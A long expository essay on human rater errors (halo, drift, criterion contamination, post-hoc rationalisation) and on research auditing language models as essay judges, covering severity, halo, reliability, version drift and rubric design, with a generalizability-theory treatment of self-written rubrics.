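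Researchers disagree about how much this matters for candidates. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* estimates that accumulated drift moved students' final scores by less than one point on scales several hundred points wide. Wind (2018), in *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments*, found that severe raters, erratic raters and raters who avoid the ends of the scale substantially affect students' estimated achievement and the categories they are placed in. These findings can both be right because the company measured change over time, while Wind examined differences between raters. A student near the pass mark can fail because of a severe rater even if raters as a group never change.

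Small effects on totals can also hide larger changes in what markers reward. In the company's data, essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. These shifts partly cancel in the total, but the total no longer measures quite the same thing.

### Halo effects and real overlap between skills

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their subordinates on separate qualities. In one set, the ratings for physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with those for intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities. He concluded that officers formed a general opinion of a man and let it influence every rating, an error he named the halo effect.

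The problem is harder with essays because some qualities do go together. Students who argue well often also have good vocabularies, so a high correlation between two criteria could reflect either halo or a real pattern among the students.

Taking the two scores from different markers can separate halo from a real correlation between the skills. Suppose marker A's scores for content and language correlate at 0.80, but A's content scores correlate with marker B's language scores at only 0.45. If the two markers' scores correlate at 0.75 on each criterion, the attenuation formula gives a true correlation between the skills of 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.60. Without halo, random errors would lower the correlation between A's own two scores from 0.60 to about 0.45. The remaining 0.35 of the observed 0.80 comes from errors that A makes on both criteria at once.

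This method misses any halo effect the markers share, such as a common preference for neat handwriting, because it treats their shared errors as a real link between the skills.

An experiment can avoid this by keeping the thing being rated constant. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with an accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, although these were the same in both, and did not realise that their general liking had affected those ratings. Rezaei and Lovorn's messy but complete exam answer is a similar test.

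Scoring one criterion at a time may reduce the halo effect, but cannot remove it if a rater's first glance at the page already creates an overall impression.

### Criterion contamination

In personnel testing, "criterion" originally meant a measure of success at work, such as sales or a supervisor's rating, which psychologists used to check whether a hiring test picked the right people. In 1950, Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor classified the ways such a measure can be biased. It may leave out part of what makes someone good at the job (criterion deficiency) or include something unrelated to it (criterion contamination). A salesperson's revenue, for example, is contaminated because it depends partly on how rich the sales territory is.

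Contamination can make a test look more valid than it is. If supervisors have seen applicants' test scores before rating their job performance, they may rate the high scorers more generously. The test will then appear to predict job performance because its scores influenced the ratings.

The psychologist Samuel Messick later described the problem for tests in general. He used the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores caused by something other than the quality being tested, and "construct underrepresentation" for the failure to cover part of that quality. A maths test has the first fault if its difficult wording makes weak readers lose marks, and may have the second if it leaves out geometry. A rubric can have both faults, and adding criteria may fix the second while making the first worse.

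Whether something is irrelevant depends on what the score is for. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) describes a British study from the 1930s in which ten teachers marked 75 children's essays by general impression and another 75 against separate criteria, including ideas, vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. Marking handwriting is reasonable if the school is teaching it, but in an exam that selects children for an academic secondary school, it probably contaminates the result, and a marker who follows the rubric faithfully cannot avoid this.

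Markers also respond to things outside the rubric. Meadows and Billington's review covers bias related to the candidate's gender and ethnicity, and contrast effects, in which a marker judges a script differently because of the one before it.

Essay length is the standard example of contamination. In 2005 Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, looked at sample essays for the new essay section of the SAT, an American college entrance test. He said that grading them by length alone would match the official mark more than 90% of the time. College Board researchers later studied a much larger set and also found that longer essays scored higher, though the relationship was weaker than Perelman's figure suggested.

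But a correlation with length does not prove contamination, because a student with more to say will write more. A researcher can try to allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates the link between score and length among essays of equal quality. Suppose score and length correlate at 0.60, score and an independent measure of quality at 0.70, and length and quality at 0.50:

partial correlation = (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.50) ÷ √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.50²)) = 0.40

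About two-thirds of the original correlation remains. Even this may overestimate contamination, because an imperfect measure of quality does not fully account for the real differences between essays. Padding some essays with repetition and checking whether their marks rise would be a more convincing test.

### Giving reasons before judging

The markers discussed so far used someone else's criteria. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), people had to come up with their own reasons before giving a rating, which is closer to what an AI judge does when it writes its own rubric.

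In the first study, 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams. According to the video methods journal JoVE, the jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th among 45 brands in an American consumer magazine, based on ratings by seven trained tasters. After tasting, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. Then everyone rated the jams.

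The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated with the experts' rankings at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who had given reasons. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people do not know exactly why they like something. When asked, they mention whatever is easy to put into words and sounds plausible, such as chunkiness, and then rate the jam on that basis.

In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others assessed every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options look more alike, since most have some good and some bad features. Analytic scoring may also make options look more alike.

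The jam result warrants caution. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, drawn from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, points out that most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them. They may have forgotten or confused the tastes and relied on features that were easy to remember. In an early version of the experiment, students who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed better with the experts, but there were only five such students.

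The same essay notes that students' ratings closely matched their stated reasons. Newell and Shanks take this as a sign that people had access to the basis of their ratings. But the students' ratings, though coherently explained, bore almost no relation to the experts', so a close match between a judge's criteria and its score does not prove that the score is good.

It is also debatable whether a student who disagrees with an expert about jam is wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tried to avoid this difficulty by asking people later whether they were happy with their choice. Forty-three women students rated five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three of humorous pictures, mostly of cats. About half first wrote down what they liked and disliked about each poster. Everyone then picked one to take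 home. Of the students who had not given reasons, 95% chose a painting, compared with 64% of those who had.

About three weeks later, the researchers reached 40 of the students by phone. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than those who had not, although both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them. This fits the idea that giving reasons changes a preference temporarily, but the sample is again small.

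Nalini Ambady found that, among people judging teachers from short video clips, those who had to report their reasons did worse than those who answered immediately, after a distraction or after a delay.

Listing criteria may distort essay marking less than jam tasting, because an essay's merits are much easier to put into words than a taste. Experience may also help. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot. The experiments therefore give us reason to doubt that listing criteria always improves a judgement, but they don't show that it usually makes an experienced marker worse.

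### Redefining merit to fit a favourite

Nobody in the jam study had a stake in which jam won, but the participants in a study by Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) probably preferred one kind of candidate. They assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. The applicant was either streetwise but short of formal education, or educated but not streetwise. Participants then rated how important being streetwise and being educated were for the job.

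The raters changed their view of what the job required, rather than describing the man and the woman as having different abilities. They considered education more important when the man was educated, and street experience more important when he was streetwise. The woman got no such benefit, but when the post was in women's studies, the bias favoured her. An employer who reasons this way can defend each decision by pointing to a genuine qualification, so the problem appears only when someone compares the criteria across candidates.

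In a third study, the discrimination disappeared among participants who rated the importance of the criteria before learning the applicant's gender. This is the strongest part of the evidence because it suggests that changing the criteria was a cause of the biased choice, not just a way to excuse it afterwards.

The bias may depend on when a study is run and who takes part. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, designed a larger replication of the hiring work in *Creative destruction in science* (2020) to test the original explanation against three others. Two of these were that participants' liberal values shape their choices and that participants guess what the study is about. But the case for committing to criteria early does not depend on which sex people favour, and a different experiment tests it on another subject.

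That experiment built on a 2011 study of people who planned to have children. Some of them believed that home care was better for children but intended to use day care. When they read about two studies with different methods and opposite results, they preferred the method of whichever study had found that day care did no harm. Charles Ebersole repeated the study with a large sample and asked some participants to say which method was more valid before seeing any results. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed Ebersole's preregistered prediction that committing to a method first would limit the effect of people's prior beliefs on how they read the evidence.

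Committing to criteria early prevents raters from changing them to favour a candidate, but it does not ensure that the criteria are useful. A hiring panel that decides in advance that the best candidate is the tallest will treat candidates fairly by that standard, even though height is irrelevant to the job. Vague criteria also leave room for favouritism, since a panel that has committed itself to "leadership" can still interpret the word to suit the candidate it prefers.

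### Reaching a mark first and finding the criteria afterwards

Experienced markers may do something similar without favouring anyone. In a 2002 study, Tom Lumley asked four trained, reliable raters to think aloud while using an analytic scale to score 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. He found that they formed a complex impression of each text on first reading, then had to reconcile it with the features of the text and the wording of the scale. The scale did not cover every case, so they worked out their own ways of handling the gaps. Lumley could not find a definite rule for how they settled conflicts between the impression and the scale, though he thought training could still make their scores consistent.

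In a 2011 study, Sue Bloxham, Pete Boyd and Susan Orr listened to 12 lecturers at two British universities think aloud as they marked student work. Many did not use the written criteria at all. Those who did mostly used them after reaching an overall judgement, to refine, check or justify it.

These studies are small, and thinking aloud may change how people mark. Think-aloud comments also cannot prove what caused a score, since a marker who says "the structure is weak" may be explaining a decision made for other reasons. But if markers do decide on a mark before filling in the rubric, the completed rubric gives a student less information than it seems to about why the essay got its mark.

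Consulting criteria after forming an impression can be honest. A lecturer who checks a first impression against a list may notice a missing argument and lower the mark. The check becomes rationalisation if it can only confirm the impression. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to measure how often markers revise their marks after consulting the criteria, and whether the revised marks are more accurate.

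### Criteria that emerge from the work

The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that markers have good reasons to depart from preset criteria. He thought no list drawn up in advance could fully capture the quality of complex work, because a piece can be excellent in a way nobody foresaw or have a serious flaw that is not on the list. Criteria also overlap, so one strength may count twice. A marker may also find an essay brilliant as a whole but only average on most criteria, or the reverse, and have no principled way to decide which result to trust.

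Stephen Wiseman, who ran an English exam for 11-year-olds in Devon, had made a similar complaint in 1949. Haswell and Elliot report that when he marked analytically, the essay he thought was obviously best often did not get the highest mark. The rubric may have missed something important, or a halo effect may have distorted his overall impression. Sadler's argument shows that a rubric can be incomplete, but we need outside evidence of quality to know whether the rubric or the impression is wrong in a particular case.

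*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) shows criteria changing during the work. It presents EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers check the output of language models. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and GPT-4 writes several automatic checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

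Nine practitioners tried it for up to 40 minutes each. In their task, a model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Seven practitioners began with the criteria and two with the grading. Most were pleased with GPT-4's suggestions, and eight said these reflected what they wanted. Once they started grading, though, five of the nine changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they met new kinds of failure and reinterpreted existing criteria.

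Hashtags caused one such change. The model had instructions not to extract them, but it sometimes removed the symbol from "#Nike" and listed Nike anyway. One participant had not considered whether this was acceptable until it happened, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others disagreed about it, although they had the same written criterion. The tool gave them both the same check, which only looked for the hashtag symbol and matched one participant's grades but not the other's.

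Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they see outputs. This seems right for a new task with unfamiliar kinds of failure. But not every change was clearly an improvement. Two participants at first required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing the model often break this rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. They may have realised that the rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model. The study had no outside measure of quality that could distinguish between these explanations.

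The grades were also uncertain. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. The nine participants were also asked whether the final checks matched their grades, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their answers ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

These findings are in tension with those of the hiring experiment. People who set their criteria early cannot change them to suit a favourite, but they may choose the wrong ones. If they wait until they have seen the work, they may notice what matters in it, or they may find reasons for a preference they already have.

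The conflict is smaller than it looks because the hiring participants could know about police work, as long as they committed to criteria before learning whose chances those criteria would affect. Similarly, a marker can read a sample of essays, write criteria based on them, and apply them unchanged to a different set. Exam boards do something like this when senior examiners settle the standard on anchor papers before the main marking begins. If a marker later finds that a criterion needs to change, they can re-mark the earlier essays. Shankar and colleagues suggest the same for developers, although they doubt that criteria ever settle completely while new outputs keep arriving.

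This advice is harder to follow when there is only one case to judge. A model asked to compare two answers to an unusual request may have no other answers to learn from, so it must use a rubric based either on the prompt alone or on the answers it is about to judge. It could generate sample answers first, but those may lack the strengths and faults that matter in the real ones.

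## AI judges audited as essay raters

A judge that writes its own rubric still has to apply it, so any severity, halo effect or instability it shows with someone else's rubric will probably also appear with its own. Researchers can measure these faults more cleanly in models than in people, because every model can score every essay several times.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen as essay raters, at a cost of about $460. The models scored 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its five competencies. Each competency is worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, for a maximum total of 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from four tasks in ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had marked every essay. Each model scored each essay three times with a fixed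 rubric. Sunkavalli chose the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, but the plan became public only afterwards.

Each reply was limited to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, so the judges had no room to reason before scoring. Judges that reason first may behave differently.

### Severity

The table shows the results for the Brazilian essays, from the most lenient judge to the most severe.

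| Judge | Average points above or below the human score | Correlation with human scores | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
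| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, more than a full step on each of the five competencies. Yet their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, so someone choosing a judge by its correlation would learn nothing about its severity.

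The human scores came from essay-correction websites that give no details about their markers, so zero in the table is not a firm standard, though the 219-point spread does not depend on it. The English essays offer a better comparison with people. The two trained raters of those essays differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges would be expected to cover a wider range than two people, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times that of the raters. All eleven judges were more severe than the human raters on all four tasks.

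Subtracting a judge's average error from its scores helps, but large errors remain. The typical error on the Brazilian essays fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays to estimate the correction, and to 160 with 100. With a hypothetical pass mark of 600, Nova Lite would wrongly fail 56% of all the essays before correction. After correction, it would wrongly fail 10% and wrongly pass 16%. A fixed correction falls short partly because a judge's severity can depend on an essay's quality. On two of the English tasks, every judge was harsher towards better essays, while on another task most judges were harsher towards weaker ones.

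The wording of the rubric also affects scoring. Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics and checked whether the judges kept the same order of severity. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, was 0.89 for the Portuguese rubric but only 0.56 for the English ones. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests with GPT-4o mini. When the researchers reworded the criteria or reversed their order, scores moved more under methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than under one that first converted the rubric into a fixed specification and adjusted the scores afterwards. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics. The wording of a self-written rubric changes each time the judge writes one, so this sensitivity could make its scores less repeatable even when the criteria mean the same thing.

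### Halo

Sunkavalli measured the halo effect by fitting a many-facet Rasch model, as in the studies of rater drift, and examining the residuals, the parts of the scores that the model does not predict. If a judge favors an essay more than the other judges do, and this raises its scores for grammar, argument and structure, the residuals for those competencies rise together. Residual halo is the average correlation between the residuals for different competencies. It averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

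The judges looked worse in the planned comparison with human raters, but those raters had marked different essays, in another language, on different traits. On two English tasks with separate trait scores, the human raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one task and about 0.26 on the other (0.148 pooled).

Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits, and analysed the judges and human raters in one model. On one task, the judges' residual halo ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other task, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more residual halo than the worse human rater on either task.

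This reversal does not prove that judges have less halo than people. The human raters' scores had not changed, but their residual halo rose sharply once the judges were added to the model. With eleven judges and only two people in the analysis, the model's estimate of an essay's quality probably reflects mostly the judges' opinion, so a person who disagrees with them about a whole essay will appear to show halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and the 0.264 figure is useful mainly for comparing the twelve judges with each other.

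In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang (2026) looked for a cause by searching the internal activity of 25 base models for a separate direction corresponding to each essay criterion. Base models have not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For longer essays, the directions were partly distinct, but they shared one dominant component, and the rest of each direction did not selectively control scoring on its own criterion. This was true even of the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters. Base models may therefore score different criteria largely by one general measure of quality, although the judges people use have had further training that could change this.

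### Reliability without accuracy

The judges were quite consistent with themselves. Sunkavalli measured this with a dependability coefficient:

dependability = variance between essays ÷ (variance between essays + variance between runs ÷ number of runs)

Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three reached it with two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the cheaper judges reached 0.90 to 1.00 with one run.

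This coefficient covers only one source of error. For the Brazilian essays, the total variation in scores divides as follows.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Judges' severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between runs | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judges' severity on particular topics | 1.0% |

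For a typical judge, then, dependability on one topic is 56.7 ÷ (56.7 + 7.8), or 0.88. If the judge is also chosen at random, every difference between judges counts as error, and the dependability of a single score falls to 56.7 ÷ 96.5, or 0.59. Averaging three runs of one judge raises it only to 0.62, because differences between runs account for little of the error. Averaging one run from each of three judges raises it to 0.81, but does not remove a bias that the judges share, such as their tendency to mark lower than people.

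Accuracy was worse than these coefficients suggest. For each English task, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's typical error with the typical difference between the two human raters. The judge's error was larger on three tasks (3.54 points versus 1.88 on one of them) and slightly smaller on the fourth (2.63 versus 2.74).

Tiwari (2026) gives a more extreme case in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Two small, older models each scored 300 answers three times. One gave the same score every time for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine human raters, although the human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly.

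### Version changes as drift

Human markers may drift because they tire, gain experience or compare each essay with the previous one. A model with fixed weights that scores each essay in a separate call doesn't drift in these ways, because nothing carries over from one essay to the next. Its scores can still vary by chance, but this variation doesn't push them in one direction over time.

However, most people who use AI judges do not control the model's weights. The judge runs on a provider's servers, and the provider can replace the model or change the software around it, sometimes without changing the model's name. The judge's severity can then change overnight for every essay, which affects comparisons between this year's students and last year's in the same way as rater drift.

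Sunkavalli measured five such changes on the Brazilian essays, and all were larger than chance would explain.

| Version change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much more severe with the next, so past updates don't show whether a future one will raise or lower scores. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two identical year groups would see average scores fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores.

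Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement with human scores. However, agreement, as measured by quadratic weighted kappa, changed in four of the five cases. The plain correlation would have revealed little of this change. Sonnet 4.6 correlated slightly better with the human scores than Sonnet 4.5, despite being much more severe.

A tester can adapt the exam boards' check for drift by scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions, which would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, would take about 100 essays. The tester needs either access to the old version or its saved scores on those essays. During the study the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4, so only eleven judges scored the English essays.

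Updating a judge that writes its own rubrics could change both its criteria and its severity. Re-scoring old essays would show only the combined effect. A tester could separate the two by also having the new version score the essays with the old version's rubrics.

### One criterion at a time, or all at once

Experiments on human markers were inconclusive about whether to split up a judgement. With AI judges, a developer can split it by asking about each existing criterion in a separate call or by breaking a broad description into narrower criteria.

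Scoring each competency in a separate call seems to reduce the halo effect. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 essays this way, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. But a smaller halo doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate, because some qualities really go together, and an overall impression carries some information about them.

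Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested accuracy directly. Three inexpensive models judged about 5,000 pairs of a response and a criterion, drawn from nine human-labelled datasets that included essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. They judged each pair twice, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in a single call that still asked for a verdict on every criterion. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a judge gained or lost by seeing the whole rubric at once, and how much more the separate calls cost.

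| Judge | Change, all nine sets | Change without the essays | Extra cost of separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 23% |

Separate calls therefore did not generally improve accuracy. They required almost five times as many requests, but the cost rose by much less, mostly because the models use tokens to reason about each criterion either way.

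On essays by learners of English, two of the judges did better with the whole rubric. Luna gained 5.9 points and Gemini 6.1, while DeepSeek lost 1.5. Luna and Gemini also became less severe, so they may have moved closer to the human standard without getting better at telling good essays from bad. Luna's accuracy on one trait, cohesion, fell from 45% to 33%. The two sets of runs took place eight days apart under undated model names, so an unannounced update could also have contributed to the changes.

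Whether the judge sees the whole rubric affects individual verdicts more than average accuracy. Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of the combinations when it saw the whole rubric. Repeating the same whole-rubric request on a sample changed 14% of the verdicts.

Breaking a broad description into narrower criteria has a poorer record. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading:

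- The single-rubric method gives the judge the human-written rubric in one call.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite that rubric in more detail first.
- The list-of-items method checks each required item in its own call and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model turn the rubric into a hierarchy of weighted criteria.
- DSPy, a software framework, automatically searches for better instructions.

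The table shows their average errors on 235 argumentative school essays, on a common scale where lower is better. This test did not include the list-of-items method.

| Judge | Single rubric | Decomposed | Metaprompt | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
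| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.300 |

Decomposition increased the error for every judge, clearly for three of them and within the margin of error for GPT-4.1 and its mini version. This result doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because a model also chose the narrower criteria and software set their weights using 85 artificial essays, which may not have resembled real ones. On a test of whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, decomposition again did worse for all five judges. Metaprompting did worse still, raising the error from 0.10–0.15 to 0.44–0.52. Having a model elaborate a good human rubric can therefore make judges much less accurate, although rewriting one rubric for a whole task is different from writing a new one for each case.

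Checking items separately helped weaker judges on one task. On 48 biology answers with up to 22 required items each, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and reduced the errors of the two mini models, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once. But all five judges did worse with the list on a test of ordering DNA through a supplier's software, so a list of clear-cut items doesn't guarantee lower error. The models tested are also fairly old, and none was a reasoning model.

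### Length, detail and examples

*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested whether a longer rubric improves accuracy, using 12,100 essays by learners of English. Four models scored each essay with the official 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it, and with only an instruction to use a scale from 0 to 5.

For three of the models, a rubric improved agreement with the experts, but the full rubric beat the summary by less than 0.01 in quadratic weighted kappa, if at all. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse as the rubric grew longer because its scores became too generous. The full rubric roughly doubled the length of the prompt, while the summary added only about a quarter. Kappa was around 0.6 even with a rubric, whereas experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9 with each other. The expert labels had only three levels (low, medium and high), so the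 test could have missed finer improvements.

Examples seem to help more than extra description. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a rubric for scoring essays on five traits. On one set of argumentative essays, asking GPT-4o about each trait in a separate call changed Kendall's tau with the human scores by between −0.03 and +0.05. Adding context and three scored essays (one good, one middling, one poor) raised it by a further 0.05 to 0.11. Llama 3.1 70B did not improve with the same additions and did significantly worse on three traits.

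Giving an AI judge fewer examples can make its scoring worse. When Huynh and colleagues cut the 10 to 18 examples in the original overall rubric to three, GPT-4o's agreement on these essays fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

The rule for combining traits also affected the result. Under the study's strict rule, one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every trait and better on at least one. This avoids arbitrary weights, but it cannot rank two essays with different strengths, and it tended to lower agreement with people's overall scores.

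When Rao and Callison-Burch tested their Autorubric toolkit on chemistry answers, giving the judge five graded answers as examples raised its accuracy modestly, from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong.

### What raters know that the rubric leaves out

Examples may help because they show where human raters set the boundaries between scores. In the study of decision models, two trained raters scored the learner essays on six traits, each from 1 to 5, and gave the same score about half the time. When the three language models scored one criterion per call, they matched the human label only 14%, 15% and 30% of the time, and at least 97% of their wrong scores were too low.

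Some of that shortfall comes from rounding. When the two raters differed by one level, Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the average up. Rounding down would have roughly doubled each judge's accuracy. But the judges also scored essays more than half a level below the unrounded average.

How far they fell short depended on the trait:

| Trait | What distinguishes the levels | Three language models, exact matches | One rater against the other |
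|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Organisation and linking devices, such as transitional words | 36% to 45% | 45% |
| Grammar | Errors "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal", "few or no" | 2% to 19% | 50% |

A reader can find transitional words just by looking at the page, but has to know how many errors are normal to decide whether an essay has "many" or only "some". The raters had been trained on essays by learners in grades 8 to 12. The judges had no such background, and their rubric defined the top level as "native-like facility", so they may have compared the essays with native speakers' writing. Raising every score by one level would have brought the judges' exact accuracy to between 47% and 60%, which suggests that they mostly set the levels too low rather than putting the essays in the wrong order.

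A comparison of two collections of chatbot replies supports this explanation. Human raters had scored the replies for how engaging they were, and the judges received identical wording for both collections. In one collection, people gave the top level 59% of the time, and the judges scored 0.7 to 1.0 levels too low. In the other, people gave it 35% of the time, and the judges scored at most 0.3 levels too low. The raters seem to have judged each reply against others in the same collection, which the judges could not see.

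Sometimes the unwritten convention is questionable. Two of three human raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. The AI judges marked it down because most such televisions are LCD screens with LED backlights. The judges were right by the rubric's wording, but the comparison with human labels counts their score as an error. In another collection, human scores for correctness correlated at 0.94 with scores for overall helpfulness, so a judge may have to share the raters' halo effect to match them.

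Rao and Callison-Burch worked out these conventions after seeing the judges' errors, and they did not run an experiment that gave the judges the missing information. The models might also share a tendency to avoid top scores, or have picked up the same habits in training. One judge doesn't fit the missing-information explanation. Perplexity's Decider is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It received the same rubric without examples, yet matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as one rater matched the other. Nothing Perplexity has disclosed about the model's training explains this. A direct test would be to give the judges sample essays for each level and see whether the shortfall disappears.

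If the explanation is broadly right, any rubric written by a person or model that doesn't know the raters' conventions will have the same gap. A model can replace "good grammar" with a list of visible features, which should make the criterion easier to apply, but it can't work out from the task alone how many errors a particular group of teachers will forgive. More careful wording may then make judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports this pattern for rubrics that were clarified without any human labels.

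Pairwise judging doesn't depend on where the raters put the boundary between a 3 and a 4, but it still depends on which qualities they cared about. A rubric written without that knowledge can lead the judge to choose the wrong response.

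## Agreement among AI judges that write their own rubrics

When a judge writes a new rubric for every case, its score can change because the model reads the response differently or because it wrote different criteria. Researchers can measure both effects with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory has a single error term. Generalizability theory instead splits the error among raters, tasks, occasions and any other factors the tester varied. Sunkavalli's breakdown of essay scores by judge, topic and run was an analysis of this kind.

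### The rubric as a source of error

Suppose a judge scores a set of answers to one exam question. It writes several rubrics for the question and scores every answer with each of them. The variance of the scores might divide like this:

- 0.50 comes from differences between the answers that persist whichever rubric the judge uses.
- 0.05 comes from rubric severity, because some rubrics are harder on every answer.
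- 0.40 is the remainder, which includes rubrics that favour particular answers and chance differences between runs.

A tester who only wants to rank the answers can ignore severity, since a strict rubric lowers all the scores together. The relative coefficient therefore leaves severity out. The absolute coefficient includes it, and is the one to use when the score itself matters, for example because there is a pass mark. If the tester averages the scores from *n* rubric draws:

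relative coefficient = response variance ÷ (response variance + remainder ÷ n)

absolute coefficient = response variance ÷ (response variance + (severity + remainder) ÷ n)

With one draw, the relative coefficient is 0.50 ÷ 0.90, or 0.56, and the absolute coefficient is 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or 0.53. Averaging five draws raises them to 0.86 and 0.85.

Running one rubric five times would help much less. Suppose 0.10 of the remainder is noise between runs and 0.30 comes from what particular rubrics reward. Five runs with the same rubric cut the noise to 0.02 but leave the 0.30 unchanged, so the relative coefficient rises only from 0.56 to 0.61.

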